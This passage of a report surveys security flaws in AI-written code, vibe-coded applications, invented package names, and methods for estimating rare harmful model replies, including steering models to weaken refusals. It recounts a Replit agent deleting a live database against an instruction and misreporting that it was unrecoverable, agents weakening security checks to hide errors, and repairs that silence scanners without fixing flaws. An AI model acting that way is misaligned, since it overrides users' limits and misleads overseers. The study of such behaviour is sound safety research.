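| Task size | What the agent has to write | Average length of the removed code |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions or fragments that contained the flaw | 155 lines |
| File | Every file that contained the flaw | 1,782 lines |
| Repository | A larger part of the project, or all of it if it is small | 4,120 lines |

The instructions describe what the code should do and never mention security. After the agent finishes, one set of hidden tests checks that the code works, and another attacks the running program to see whether the old vulnerability is back.

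Wu and colleagues wrote new tests because many existing ones only searched the code for particular words. To check the new tests, they pasted the text of each fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which have no effect when the program runs. If the security tests passed this program, they were matching words rather than detecting attacks, so the researchers dropped the task.

Six agents each had one attempt at every task.

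| Model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Works and is secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

The first two columns of results cover the 450 tasks, and the last covers the 150 vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 produced 410 working solutions, of which 297 (72%) contained the old vulnerability. The ranking at the top means little, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only two tasks out of 450.

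With one attempt per task, the test can't give the elicitation probability for any particular task. But the six models often failed on the same tasks. On 252 of them, no model wrote a working, secure solution, and all six did so on only 19. For 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities, every model failed at every size.

Larger tasks were harder to complete, but the code written for them was no less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working, secure code for 20.0% of the function tasks and 30.7% of the repository tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the original design, including its flaw, while an agent writing a whole module can choose a safer one. Taking more steps didn't help much. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest steps per task, and three of the other models used about twice as many but produced less secure code.

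### Flaws that agents avoid and flaws they miss

Agents did best when the protection was part of ordinary careful programming, such as checking that a list isn't empty before reading from it, and worst when they had to decide who should be allowed to see or do something.

| Type of weakness | Code works and is secure, all six models |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Unsafe file paths and uploads | 24.3% |
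| Injection, including SQL injection | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Missing checks on input | 14.6% |
| Making the server fetch forbidden addresses | 2.4% |
| Revealing private information | 0.7% |

One task involved a service that attaches storage drives by running a system command. Four models sent the command's parts to the system as a list, so a malicious file path would be treated only as a path. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into one line of text, which would let an attacker add a second command after a semicolon. All six versions passed the functional tests.

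In another task, users of a program called LocalAI could give the server an address from which to load a model. All six agents wrote code that would open any file on the server's disk, including its list of user accounts. The official fix adds one check that the file is inside the models folder. The instructions didn't specify which files users were allowed to read, so an agent would have had to infer this from the program's purpose.

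Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four models, adding one sentence that asked for code without plausible vulnerabilities. The share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and to about 38% for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, with almost no loss of working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only one percentage point. Even with the added instruction, the models almost never prevented leaks of private information or requests to forbidden addresses.

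### Why these are not everyday flaw rates

The researchers selected difficult cases for the benchmark, so its results don't show that three-quarters of AI-written code is insecure. They scored each vulnerability (CVE) by averaging its percentile ranks for the number of files the fix changed, the number of lines it changed and the size of the project. They took the highest-scoring CVEs in each language while covering every type of weakness, and experts then gave priority to the most severe types.

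Every task also involves code where a serious flaw is known to be possible. Much everyday code, such as a function that formats dates, carries no comparable risk. If one programming request in 50 were risky and an agent got 72% of those wrong, it would introduce a serious flaw in about 1.4% of all requests. If one request in five were risky, the figure would be about 14%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of requests that are risky, and it probably varies greatly between projects such as a hobbyist's game and a bank's website.

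Memorised code may also have raised the failure rate. The security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, along with its vulnerability. This can't happen in quite the same way when an agent writes a new program.

The test also makes agents look safer than they are because it checks only for the known vulnerability, so a solution that passes may still have other flaws. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the study and used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the tests and instructions. This could have biased the results, but it seems to have had little effect, since the model finished in the middle of the table.

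### Veracode's tests

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has tested the security of AI-written code since 2025 with a set of 80 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and C#. The prompts don't mention security, and each task tests for one of four weaknesses. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% for the summer, up from 55% in the company's first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks. In October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62% and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had tied for the highest score yet, 73%.

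The October announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier, so the new record of 73% is a gain of one percentage point rather than five. If each model attempts 80 independent tasks once, the margin of error on 73% is about 10 percentage points, so the three scores are hard to tell apart.

The average has problems too. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found that the 18 models' October scores do average 62%, but the pass rates average only 50% across the four weaknesses and 53% across the four languages. Different weights could explain this, but Veracode hasn't published its weights. Similarly, in the summer report, large models averaged 53% and medium and small models 51%, all below the overall average of 56%. Veracode also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some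 of the increase may come from the addition of stronger models.

The results for each weakness changed very little. The table compares them with Wu and colleagues' results for the two weaknesses that both tests cover.

| Weakness | Veracode, July 2026 | Vonk, on Veracode's October 2026 results | Wu and colleagues, working code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% secure | 87% secure | Not compared |
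| SQL injection | 83% secure | 84% secure | 24% secure |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% secure | 18% secure | 35% secure |
| Log injection | 12% secure | 13% secure | Not compared |

In cross-site scripting, a program puts a visitor's text into a web page in a form that other people's browsers may run as code. In log injection, a visitor's text reaches a log file unfiltered, so an attacker can forge entries. Models can often prevent cross-site scripting by choosing a standard safe function. To prevent log injection, models have to follow the text through the whole program, and Veracode has seen no lasting improvement on this task since it began testing.

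The two tests rank SQL injection and cross-site scripting in opposite orders. They used different models, but a gap between 83% and 24% for the same weakness suggests that the choice of tasks strongly affects the results. A company can't use either figure alone to predict how often its own assistant will write an SQL injection flaw.

Some of the October improvement is probably real. Kadam tested 13 current models on several benchmarks and found that more capable models wrote more secure code. Veracode sells scanners, which is a reason to check its numbers, but its flaw rates are similar to those in independent studies and lower than some.

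### Broken by Default

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports the highest rate of vulnerable code from short prompts. The researchers gave seven models 500 prompts each on memory, arithmetic, passwords, encryption and user input, and their analyser found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. Rates by model ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, both now several generations old.

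Arithmetic was the worst category, with flaws in 87% of programs. A typical example is a C program that reserves memory for n whole numbers of four bytes each. If the computer calculates 4 × n with 32 bits, any result of 2³² or more wraps around to start again from zero. With n = 2³⁰ + 1, the true answer is 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program therefore reserves room for one number and then tries to store more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

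Blain and Noiseux used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a mathematical formula, to find inputs like this n. It succeeded for 1,055 findings, which they describe as formally proven to be exploitable. That overstates the result, because Z3 shows only that a formula has a solution. Most current computers would do this multiplication with 64 bits, and the same n would cause no overflow. An attacker would also need some way to choose n. The researchers also attacked seven selected flaws and caused real failures in six, so at least some of the findings are serious.

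In a smaller sample, six established code scanners missed 88 of 90 flaws that Z3 had confirmed. Blain and Noiseux conclude that ordinary scanners can't detect these flaws. The scanners may instead report an overflow only when an outsider can control the number that causes it. The two researchers founded Cobalt AI, whose analyser they used, so they have a commercial interest in the first explanation.

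The next table compares these rates with those from BaxBench, a test in which researchers attack model-written web applications. None of the rates measures how often AI-written code has flaws in everyday use.

| Test | Tasks | Share with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Scenarios built around 18 weaknesses | About 40% of programs |
| Veracode, October 2026 | Tasks built around four weaknesses | 38% of tasks |
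| Blain and Noiseux | Prompts in five security-critical areas | 56% of programs |
| BaxBench, described by Kadam | Web applications | About half of working programs |
| Wu and colleagues | Difficult cases of known vulnerabilities | 72% to 82% of working programs |

### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents usually add to existing software and often imitate it. Pearce and colleagues noticed that putting a safe or unsafe example in Copilot's prompt changed the security of the code it wrote next. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in agents that choose which files to read.

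In their more realistic experiment, the researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project at the site of a known memory flaw. They prepared two versions of the rest of the project, one in which similar code was mostly safe and one in which it was mostly unsafe, and gave the agent the same task in both. Across 20 pairs and five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the mostly unsafe version. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts in the mostly safe version and 42% in the mostly unsafe one.

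The choice of instructions changed the size of this gap.

| Added instruction | Gap between safe and unsafe surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 percentage points |
| Follow the project's style | 39 to 55 percentage points |
| Avoid copying bugs, or follow good security practice | 11 to 32 percentage points |

When reminded about security, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every attempt where the surrounding code was safe, but still failed to in 32% of attempts where it was unsafe. Testing an agent in a clean project could therefore mislead a developer about how the agent will behave in an old project with unsafe code.

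The effect was much smaller when the agent didn't need the surrounding code. In 96 tasks, three agents each wrote a new web application in a folder that already held unrelated applications. Unsafe applications in the folder lowered the share of working, secure solutions by 3.4 percentage points on average, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications with flaws that couldn't occur in the new one made little difference.

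Sun and colleagues warn that copied flaws could be copied again, making a project steadily less secure. This is plausible, but they tested only one addition at a time. They also chose places where the project contained similar code, so the 35-point gap doesn't apply to every change an agent makes. Because agents copy existing code, repairing old flaws also makes their new code safer.

### The gap between writing and reviewing

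When asked, models can often find flaws in code they have just written. Sun and colleagues took solutions that contained the target flaw and asked the agent, in the same conversation, whether its code had any bugs. Three models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, with rates from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Without this question, they rarely mentioned a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 12% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

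Blain and Noiseux had found a similar gap with older models, which recognised 70 of 89 of their own flaws (78.7%). They compared this figure with the 55.8% flaw rate, but the two come from different samples. The reviewed programs came from an earlier set of 50 prompts, on which five models had a flaw rate of 64.8%. Telling those models to write secure code lowered the rate only to 60.8%, a much smaller improvement than Wu and colleagues later found with most of the newer models they tested.

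These results suggest that many flaws don't come from a lack of knowledge. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the code that way, the agents mentioned following similar unsafe code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. Models don't always explain their own output accurately, but the comparison between safe and unsafe projects supports this explanation.

Agents also tend to test for mistakes rather than attacks. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports settings from an uploaded file. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed an error in how the service handled damaged files. None of the checks used a file designed to cause harm, and all four hidden attacks succeeded.

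A separate review step is therefore a promising and inexpensive defence, but its value is uncertain. In both studies, models reviewed only code that contained a flaw, so the results don't show how often a model would report a flaw in safe code. Suppose 40 of 100 programs are vulnerable, and a reviewer finds 70% of those flaws but also flags 30% of the safe programs. It would report 28 real flaws and 18 false ones, and miss 12. Developers who receive many false reports may start ignoring the reports.

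An agent that repairs code automatically can clear a security scanner's warnings without removing the vulnerability. Kadam compared 66 techniques for improving AI-written code and found that the security techniques reduced scanner warnings much more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

### Comparison with human programmers

People also write insecure code, so the flaw rates alone don't show that AI has made software less safe. All the vulnerabilities in the Last Secure Code Benchmark come from existing software, most of it written by people. Wu and colleagues selected places where the original programmers had failed, so an agent's 25% can't show that the agent is worse than a person. A fair comparison would need human programmers to attempt the same tasks from the same instructions.

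Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human-written and AI-written code using 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. They took the human functions from open-source projects and gave a short description of each to AI models, which wrote their own versions. In Python and Java, automatic scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions. In C, where programmers have to manage memory themselves, the human versions had more of the severe memory flaws.

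The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, so they offered fewer places for mistakes. They were also first drafts, while other programmers may have reviewed and revised the human functions over several years. The models in the main comparison are older, but a small test with Claude Opus 4.8 still found security problems in about a third of 600 tasks, which Improta and colleagues had chosen from those most likely to cause trouble.

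Other comparisons give mixed results. Kadam describes a study in which Asare and colleagues gave Copilot scenarios where people had introduced vulnerabilities in C and C++. Copilot repeated the vulnerability more often than it wrote the fix, but unlike the original programmers, who had introduced all the vulnerabilities, it did not repeat it every time. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That overconfidence could matter as much as the flaws, because programmers who trust their code have less reason to check it.

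Whether AI writes less secure code than people depends on the language, the model and how carefully someone reviews the code. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that it does. But an assistant can write far more code in a day than a programmer can, so the total number of flaws could grow even if its flaw rate is lower.

### Common flaws and rare consequences

Insecure code was common in all of these tests, so the tail risk lies in its consequences. A lower flaw rate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose an assistant leaves 400 flaws in 1,000 programs, and one flaw would expose a million customer records while attackers never use the other 399. A better assistant that avoids half of the flaws at random would still have a 50% chance of leaving the dangerous one. That chance would be higher if the assistant had mostly learned to avoid the easy flaws and the dangerous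 one was hard to avoid.

Different AI-written programs may also share flaws. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions resemble each other more than human-written ones do. If thousands of developers receive the same unsafe pattern from the same model, an attacker who learns to exploit it in one program may be able to do the same in many others. Evidence of how often this happens has to come from CVE entries and breaches of deployed software.

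## Damage from AI-written code in real software

Most flaws in AI-written code never harm anyone. A flaw leads to a break-in only if someone accepts the code and deploys it where outsiders can reach the flaw. An attacker must then find and exploit it before anyone repairs it.

### From a flaw to a loss

The expected loss from one flawed generation is the product of the probabilities of these steps, multiplied by the severity S:

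expected loss = P(accepted) × P(deployed) × P(reachable) × P(found) × P(exploited before a fix) × S

Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The table follows a million flaws through the steps, using invented numbers.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accepts the code | 50% | 500,000 |
| Someone deploys it | 20% | 100,000 |
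| Outsiders can reach the flaw | 50% | 50,000 |
| An attacker finds it | 1% | 500 |
| The attacker exploits it before a fix | 20% | 100 |

If the average break-in costs $2 million, the expected loss is $200 per flaw, although 999,900 of the million flaws cost nothing. Halving any of the probabilities halves the expected loss, so repairing flaws faster can help as much as using a model that writes half as many. S has to be the average severity of exploited flaws, which is probably higher than the average for all flaws because attackers look for valuable targets.

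The first three steps are common in vibe coding, where people describe a program to an AI agent and accept its code with little or no review. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 applications from GitHub in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. About 11% were live on the internet. They used AI agents to search a random sample of 200 live web applications for flaws, then checked the results against the code and the live sites. They found 1,186 exploitable vulnerabilities in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). About two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

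If the sample is representative, about one in ten web applications in the full collection was both online and exploitable. The study had no comparison group of human-written applications, and it doesn't show how often attackers found the flaws. One of the exploitable applications belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large volume of customer information, though some of the others may have few users and little worth stealing.

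Many of the flaws were shortcuts that nobody had removed. One login page contained a note to add password checking later, and the live version let in anyone who entered a registered email address. In 100 cases, the agent had made a visible error go away by weakening a security check.

### Counting AI-linked vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of reported vulnerabilities that researchers have traced to AI coding tools. It had 74 entries by March 20, 2026, and 78 by March 24, the last date its dashboard covers. Forty-three of the 78 were of high or critical severity.

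To check whether an AI tool introduced a vulnerability, Vibe Security Radar first finds the commit (a saved change to a project) that fixed it. Software then traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced the flaw and looks for an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. Finally, Vibe Security Radar uses a language model to assess whether that commit really caused the vulnerability.

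This method misses many cases. It needs a fix to trace, and only 24% of the 46,831 advisories on the dashboard came with one. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no signature, and programmers can remove the signatures of other tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the Radar's founder, Hanqing Zhao, says that OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on vibe coding, had more than 300 security advisories, but his team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Zhao estimates, by rough extrapolation from projects like OpenClaw, that the true number of AI-linked cases is five to ten times the Radar's count.

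Dividing 74 by the number of advisories doesn't give AI's share of vulnerabilities either, because AI may have written code in the other cases too. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao explains that his team could not detect AI involvement in them.

The number of new cases rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The amount of AI-written code is growing too, so this rise doesn't show that the code is getting worse. By early 2026, Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, according to Zhao.

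A reported vulnerability also may not have been used in a break-in. One entry on the list let outsiders without an account become administrators of an application called MyTube. Another, in the wolfSSL encryption library, can be exploited only with physical access to the chip that runs the code. Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches", but the Radar doesn't count breaches.

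### Studies of public repositories

Repository studies also cover code with no reported vulnerabilities. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned files whose comments credited an AI tool, usually ChatGPT. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for AI signatures in commits and scanned each project before and after the change. *SWE-chat* (2026) compared commits with different amounts of human involvement. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents with those from people.

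| Study | Code examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files, collected in February 2024 | 12.1% of files had a detectable weakness |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits from five AI assistants | 1.7% of commits introduced a security issue |
| SWE-chat | Commits by real users of coding agents | New flaws per 1,000 lines: 0.47 for vibe coding, 0.15 for people working with AI, 0.12 for people alone |
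| Kraishan | 8,933 pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Possible weakness in 2.9% of agents' requests and 4.6% of people's |

These rates are far below those in the security benchmarks, where every task carries a risk. But they are compatible with Deng and colleagues' finding that 91% of the live applications were vulnerable. If each commit had an independent 1.7% chance of adding a flaw, an application with 50 commits would have a 58% chance of containing at least one. Scanners also tend to miss mistakes about who may see which data, the most common type of flaw in the live applications.

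SWE-chat and Kraishan seem to disagree about whether AI-written code is less secure than human code. The difference may come from supervision. Kraishan studied projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), where people often give agents limited tasks and review the results. In SWE-chat, code that people wrote together with AI was almost as secure as code they wrote alone, but code from vibe coding was much less secure. People may use vibe coding for different kinds of projects, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that supervision caused the difference.

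The rate in Kraishan's study also varied widely between agents. The search found a possible weakness in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 1.6% of Cursor's, but Claude Code's were typically about five times as long. The search matched text patterns and could not confirm that any flaw was exploitable.

All of these studies can misclassify unmarked AI code as human code. Such errors lower the count of AI-linked flaws and can make the human and AI groups look more alike than they are.

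Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the issues AI had introduced were still in the latest version of the code, including some that were more than nine months old. Most of these issues concerned maintainability rather than security, so the share of vulnerabilities that remain could be quite different.

### One flaw in many applications

Losses are correlated when one event can cause many of them at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have an AI-built application with a 0.1% chance of a break-in each year. In one case, every application has a different flaw and the break-ins are independent. In the other, all the applications share one flaw, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that an attacker discovers it and breaks into all of them.

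| Measure | Different flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected break-ins per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year without any | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| VaR, worst 1% of years | 18 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of years | About 19 | 1,000 |

If the flaws all differed, an insurer with enough money for 20 break-ins a year could almost always pay. With a shared flaw, it would probably go decades without a claim and might then face 10,000 at once. Past losses would be a poor guide to this risk because most records would show no losses.

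Real applications fall between these extremes because they run on different systems and some owners repair flaws sooner than others. Zhao expects many applications to share flaws because millions of developers use the same models. When a flaw has a shared cause, an AI company can keep it out of new applications by correcting its model or instructions, though old applications still need their own repairs.

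### Exposed data, leaked code and a deleted database

A single flaw affected many sites built with Lovable, a popular vibe-coding service. Their databases lacked adequate row-level security, the rules that decide which records each user may see. A page could look normal and show visitors only their own data, even though an outsider could query the database directly and get everyone's. The official record, CVE-2025-48757, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to Deng and colleagues. The record describes what attackers could do but doesn't include how much data they took. Fixing the flaw meant correcting the rules in each affected database, which could not recover data that someone had already copied.

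An AI-written product can also leak information even when the application's own code is correct. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes how, on March 31, 2026, Anthropic published a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a debugging file that contained about 512,000 lines of the product's private source code. The packaging rules had failed to exclude the file, and a known bug in another tool made the problem worse. Anthropic could replace the package but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

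Xie treats the leak as a failure of vibe coding because the head of Claude Code's development had said that the tool wrote all of his contributions. That statement doesn't establish that AI wrote the faulty packaging rule, and people make such packaging mistakes too. The leak is better evidence that companies need to check the contents of a finished package, since testing the application would not have revealed the extra file.

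A coding agent can also destroy data without any attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, described on X how a Replit agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building. He had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent's output stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

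This kind of accident causes permanent data loss only if the agent runs a destructive command, has permission to run it on live data, and no usable backup exists. Lemkin lost time but not his database because a usable backup existed. Separating the databases makes it less likely that the agent can run such a command on live data, and unlike an instruction to the agent, it doesn't depend on the model obeying.

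### Invented package names

Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can register the invented name for free and upload a malicious package. The next person or agent to follow the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

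Spracklen and colleagues carried out the best-known study of models recommending software packages that do not exist. They tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended and 21.7% of those from open models did not exist.

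*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that leading models from 2026 still invent packages, at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. Even the best of them produced 1,098 invented recommendations from 39,969 prompts, or about one in every 36. These contained only 605 different names, so some names came up repeatedly. This repetition helps attackers, who can prompt a model, see which false names it repeats and register those.

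How often a model invents packages that don't exist depends on the model and the programming language. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tests eight models in four languages and finds that all of them invent some packages, though larger versions have rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller ones. A DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 13% of its Python packages but 45% of its Rust packages.

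*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* reports that people have registered some of the package names that models invented, at least one of them with malware. Models also still recommend names that once carried malware. Checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough, because an attacker may have registered it. Installing only from a list of reviewed packages would be safer, but programmers would have to wait for approval of new ones.

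### AI as a defender

AI tools also find and repair vulnerabilities, so counting only the flaws they introduce exaggerates the damage. Liu and colleagues found that AI commits removed thousands of issues, though they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

AI was also good at finding flaws when Deng and colleagues used it to audit the 200 live applications. The AI auditors produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 by merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced. A separate AI agent then tested whether each flaw was exploitable and kept 1,287. People confirmed 1,186 of these, or 92%. The audit took about 128 hours of computing time, which suggests that even small companies could check their applications this way.

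Models' repairs to their own code are not fully reliable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 security-sensitive prompts and then repair them. Advice from a second model reduced the number of scanner warnings by 42% on average, and including the scanners' warnings increased the reduction to 57%. But 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of warning. The 57% figure may overstate the improvement, because the models had seen warnings from the same scanners that graded their repairs. Surikov also checked only that the repaired programs were valid Python, not that they still worked.

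Attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, which makes it more likely that a flaw will lead to a loss. The technology news site TNW calls the risk from AI-discovered vulnerabilities "real but modest" on the evidence so far. It cautions that signs of exploitation often appear long after a flaw becomes public, and that large bug-hunting projects such as Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak began only in May 2026.

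Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on how quickly people install fixes. A company with security staff may install them within days, but someone who built an application without reading its code may never learn that it needs one.

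## Measuring how often a model gives a harmful reply

To tell whether a fix has made a rare failure rarer, a developer needs to know how often the failure happened before. A tester can calculate the probability of one known text, such as a memorised passage, directly from the model's token probabilities. But harmful replies can take too many forms for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities, so the tester has to sample replies and have a judge decide which ones are harmful.

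### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five open models with safety training. They sent each request 10,000 times, sampling at a temperature of 1, and also generated one reply to each with greedy decoding for comparison. A small language model scored the replies from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

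| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful reply to one of 313 requests. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful reply to 56 of them.

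The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it overtook Qwen after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen when one model's risk is concentrated in fewer requests than the other's. Suppose model A gives harmful replies half the time to 10% of requests and never to the rest, while model B gives them at a rate of 1 in 5,000 to every request. After one sample per request, A will have given a harmful reply to about 5% of requests and B to about 0.02%. After 10,000 samples per request, those figures will be 10% for A and about 86% for B.

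The right-hand column of the table is a poor measure of the risk to ordinary users, because a request counts once whether 1 or 5,000 of its 10,000 replies were harmful. In the invented example, a user who asks once is 250 times as likely to get a harmful reply from A as from B, but an attacker who asks repeatedly could get one from B on almost any subject. To distinguish these cases, a tester needs the elicitation probability of each request.

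### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request meant generating and judging more than 15 million replies for the five models. Even 10,000 replies per request are too few to measure rates far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of replies needed by using importance sampling, a standard statistical method. The tester samples from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, then corrects the estimated rate for the alteration.

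Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability P is the total probability of all the harmful replies:

P = Σ p(x) h(x)

If q(x) is the probability that the altered model writes the same reply, multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over replies from the altered model, with each harmful reply weighted by p(x)/q(x). To estimate it, the tester draws k replies from the altered model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by k. Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, so the tester can calculate the weight of any reply. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can write every harmful reply that the original can.

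Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 0.0001. A tester who draws 500 replies from the original model has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply (0.9999^500). If the altered model gives a harmful reply half the time, about 250 of its 500 replies will be harmful. In the simplest case, each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001.

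The margin of error in this case is about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about five million replies to be as precise, which is 10,000 times as many. In practice, the difference is much smaller because the weights vary from reply to reply, and a few large ones can dominate the total.

### The altered model and the saving

Angell and colleagues made their altered models with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. They used it to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Stronger steering produces harmful replies more often, but those replies are less like what the original model would write, so the weights become more uneven. The researchers could soften the change by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching to the original model after the first part of a reply. They tried many combinations on a tenth of the requests and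 kept the one they expected to give the steadiest estimates.

The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The reduction was largest for the rarest behaviours, and estimating rates of around one in 10,000 took only 500 replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in replies to harmless but leading questions, though the test used only 20 questions for each behaviour.

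The lowest estimates are hard to check. Even the reference values are rough, because ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also excluded from the comparison any request that drew no harmful replies in 10,000 attempts. For one such request, they estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at five in a trillion. At that rate, it would take about 200 billion replies to see one harmful one, so it is safer to read the figure as "extremely rare" than as a measurement.

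### Rewording a request

To test how much the wording of a request matters, Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword each request 25 times. The rewordings were not meant to get around the models' safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309. Some rewordings changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. The table shows the results for a question about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender.

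| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Estimated at zero | 14 in 100 |

The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, because chance errors help put it at the top. The researchers therefore checked the effect by ordinary sampling, with 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Switching from the original wording to the worst rewording raised the share of requests with at least one harmful reply from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

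One bad wording can dominate the average. For the question about xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's 0.19 on the worst rewording would alone bring the average over all 25 to 0.0076, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original. A tester with a limited budget may therefore learn more from a few hundred replies to each of many wordings than from a very precise estimate for one. Estimates for many wordings can also help predict the worst result among untested queries.

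### Failures that the altered model rarely writes

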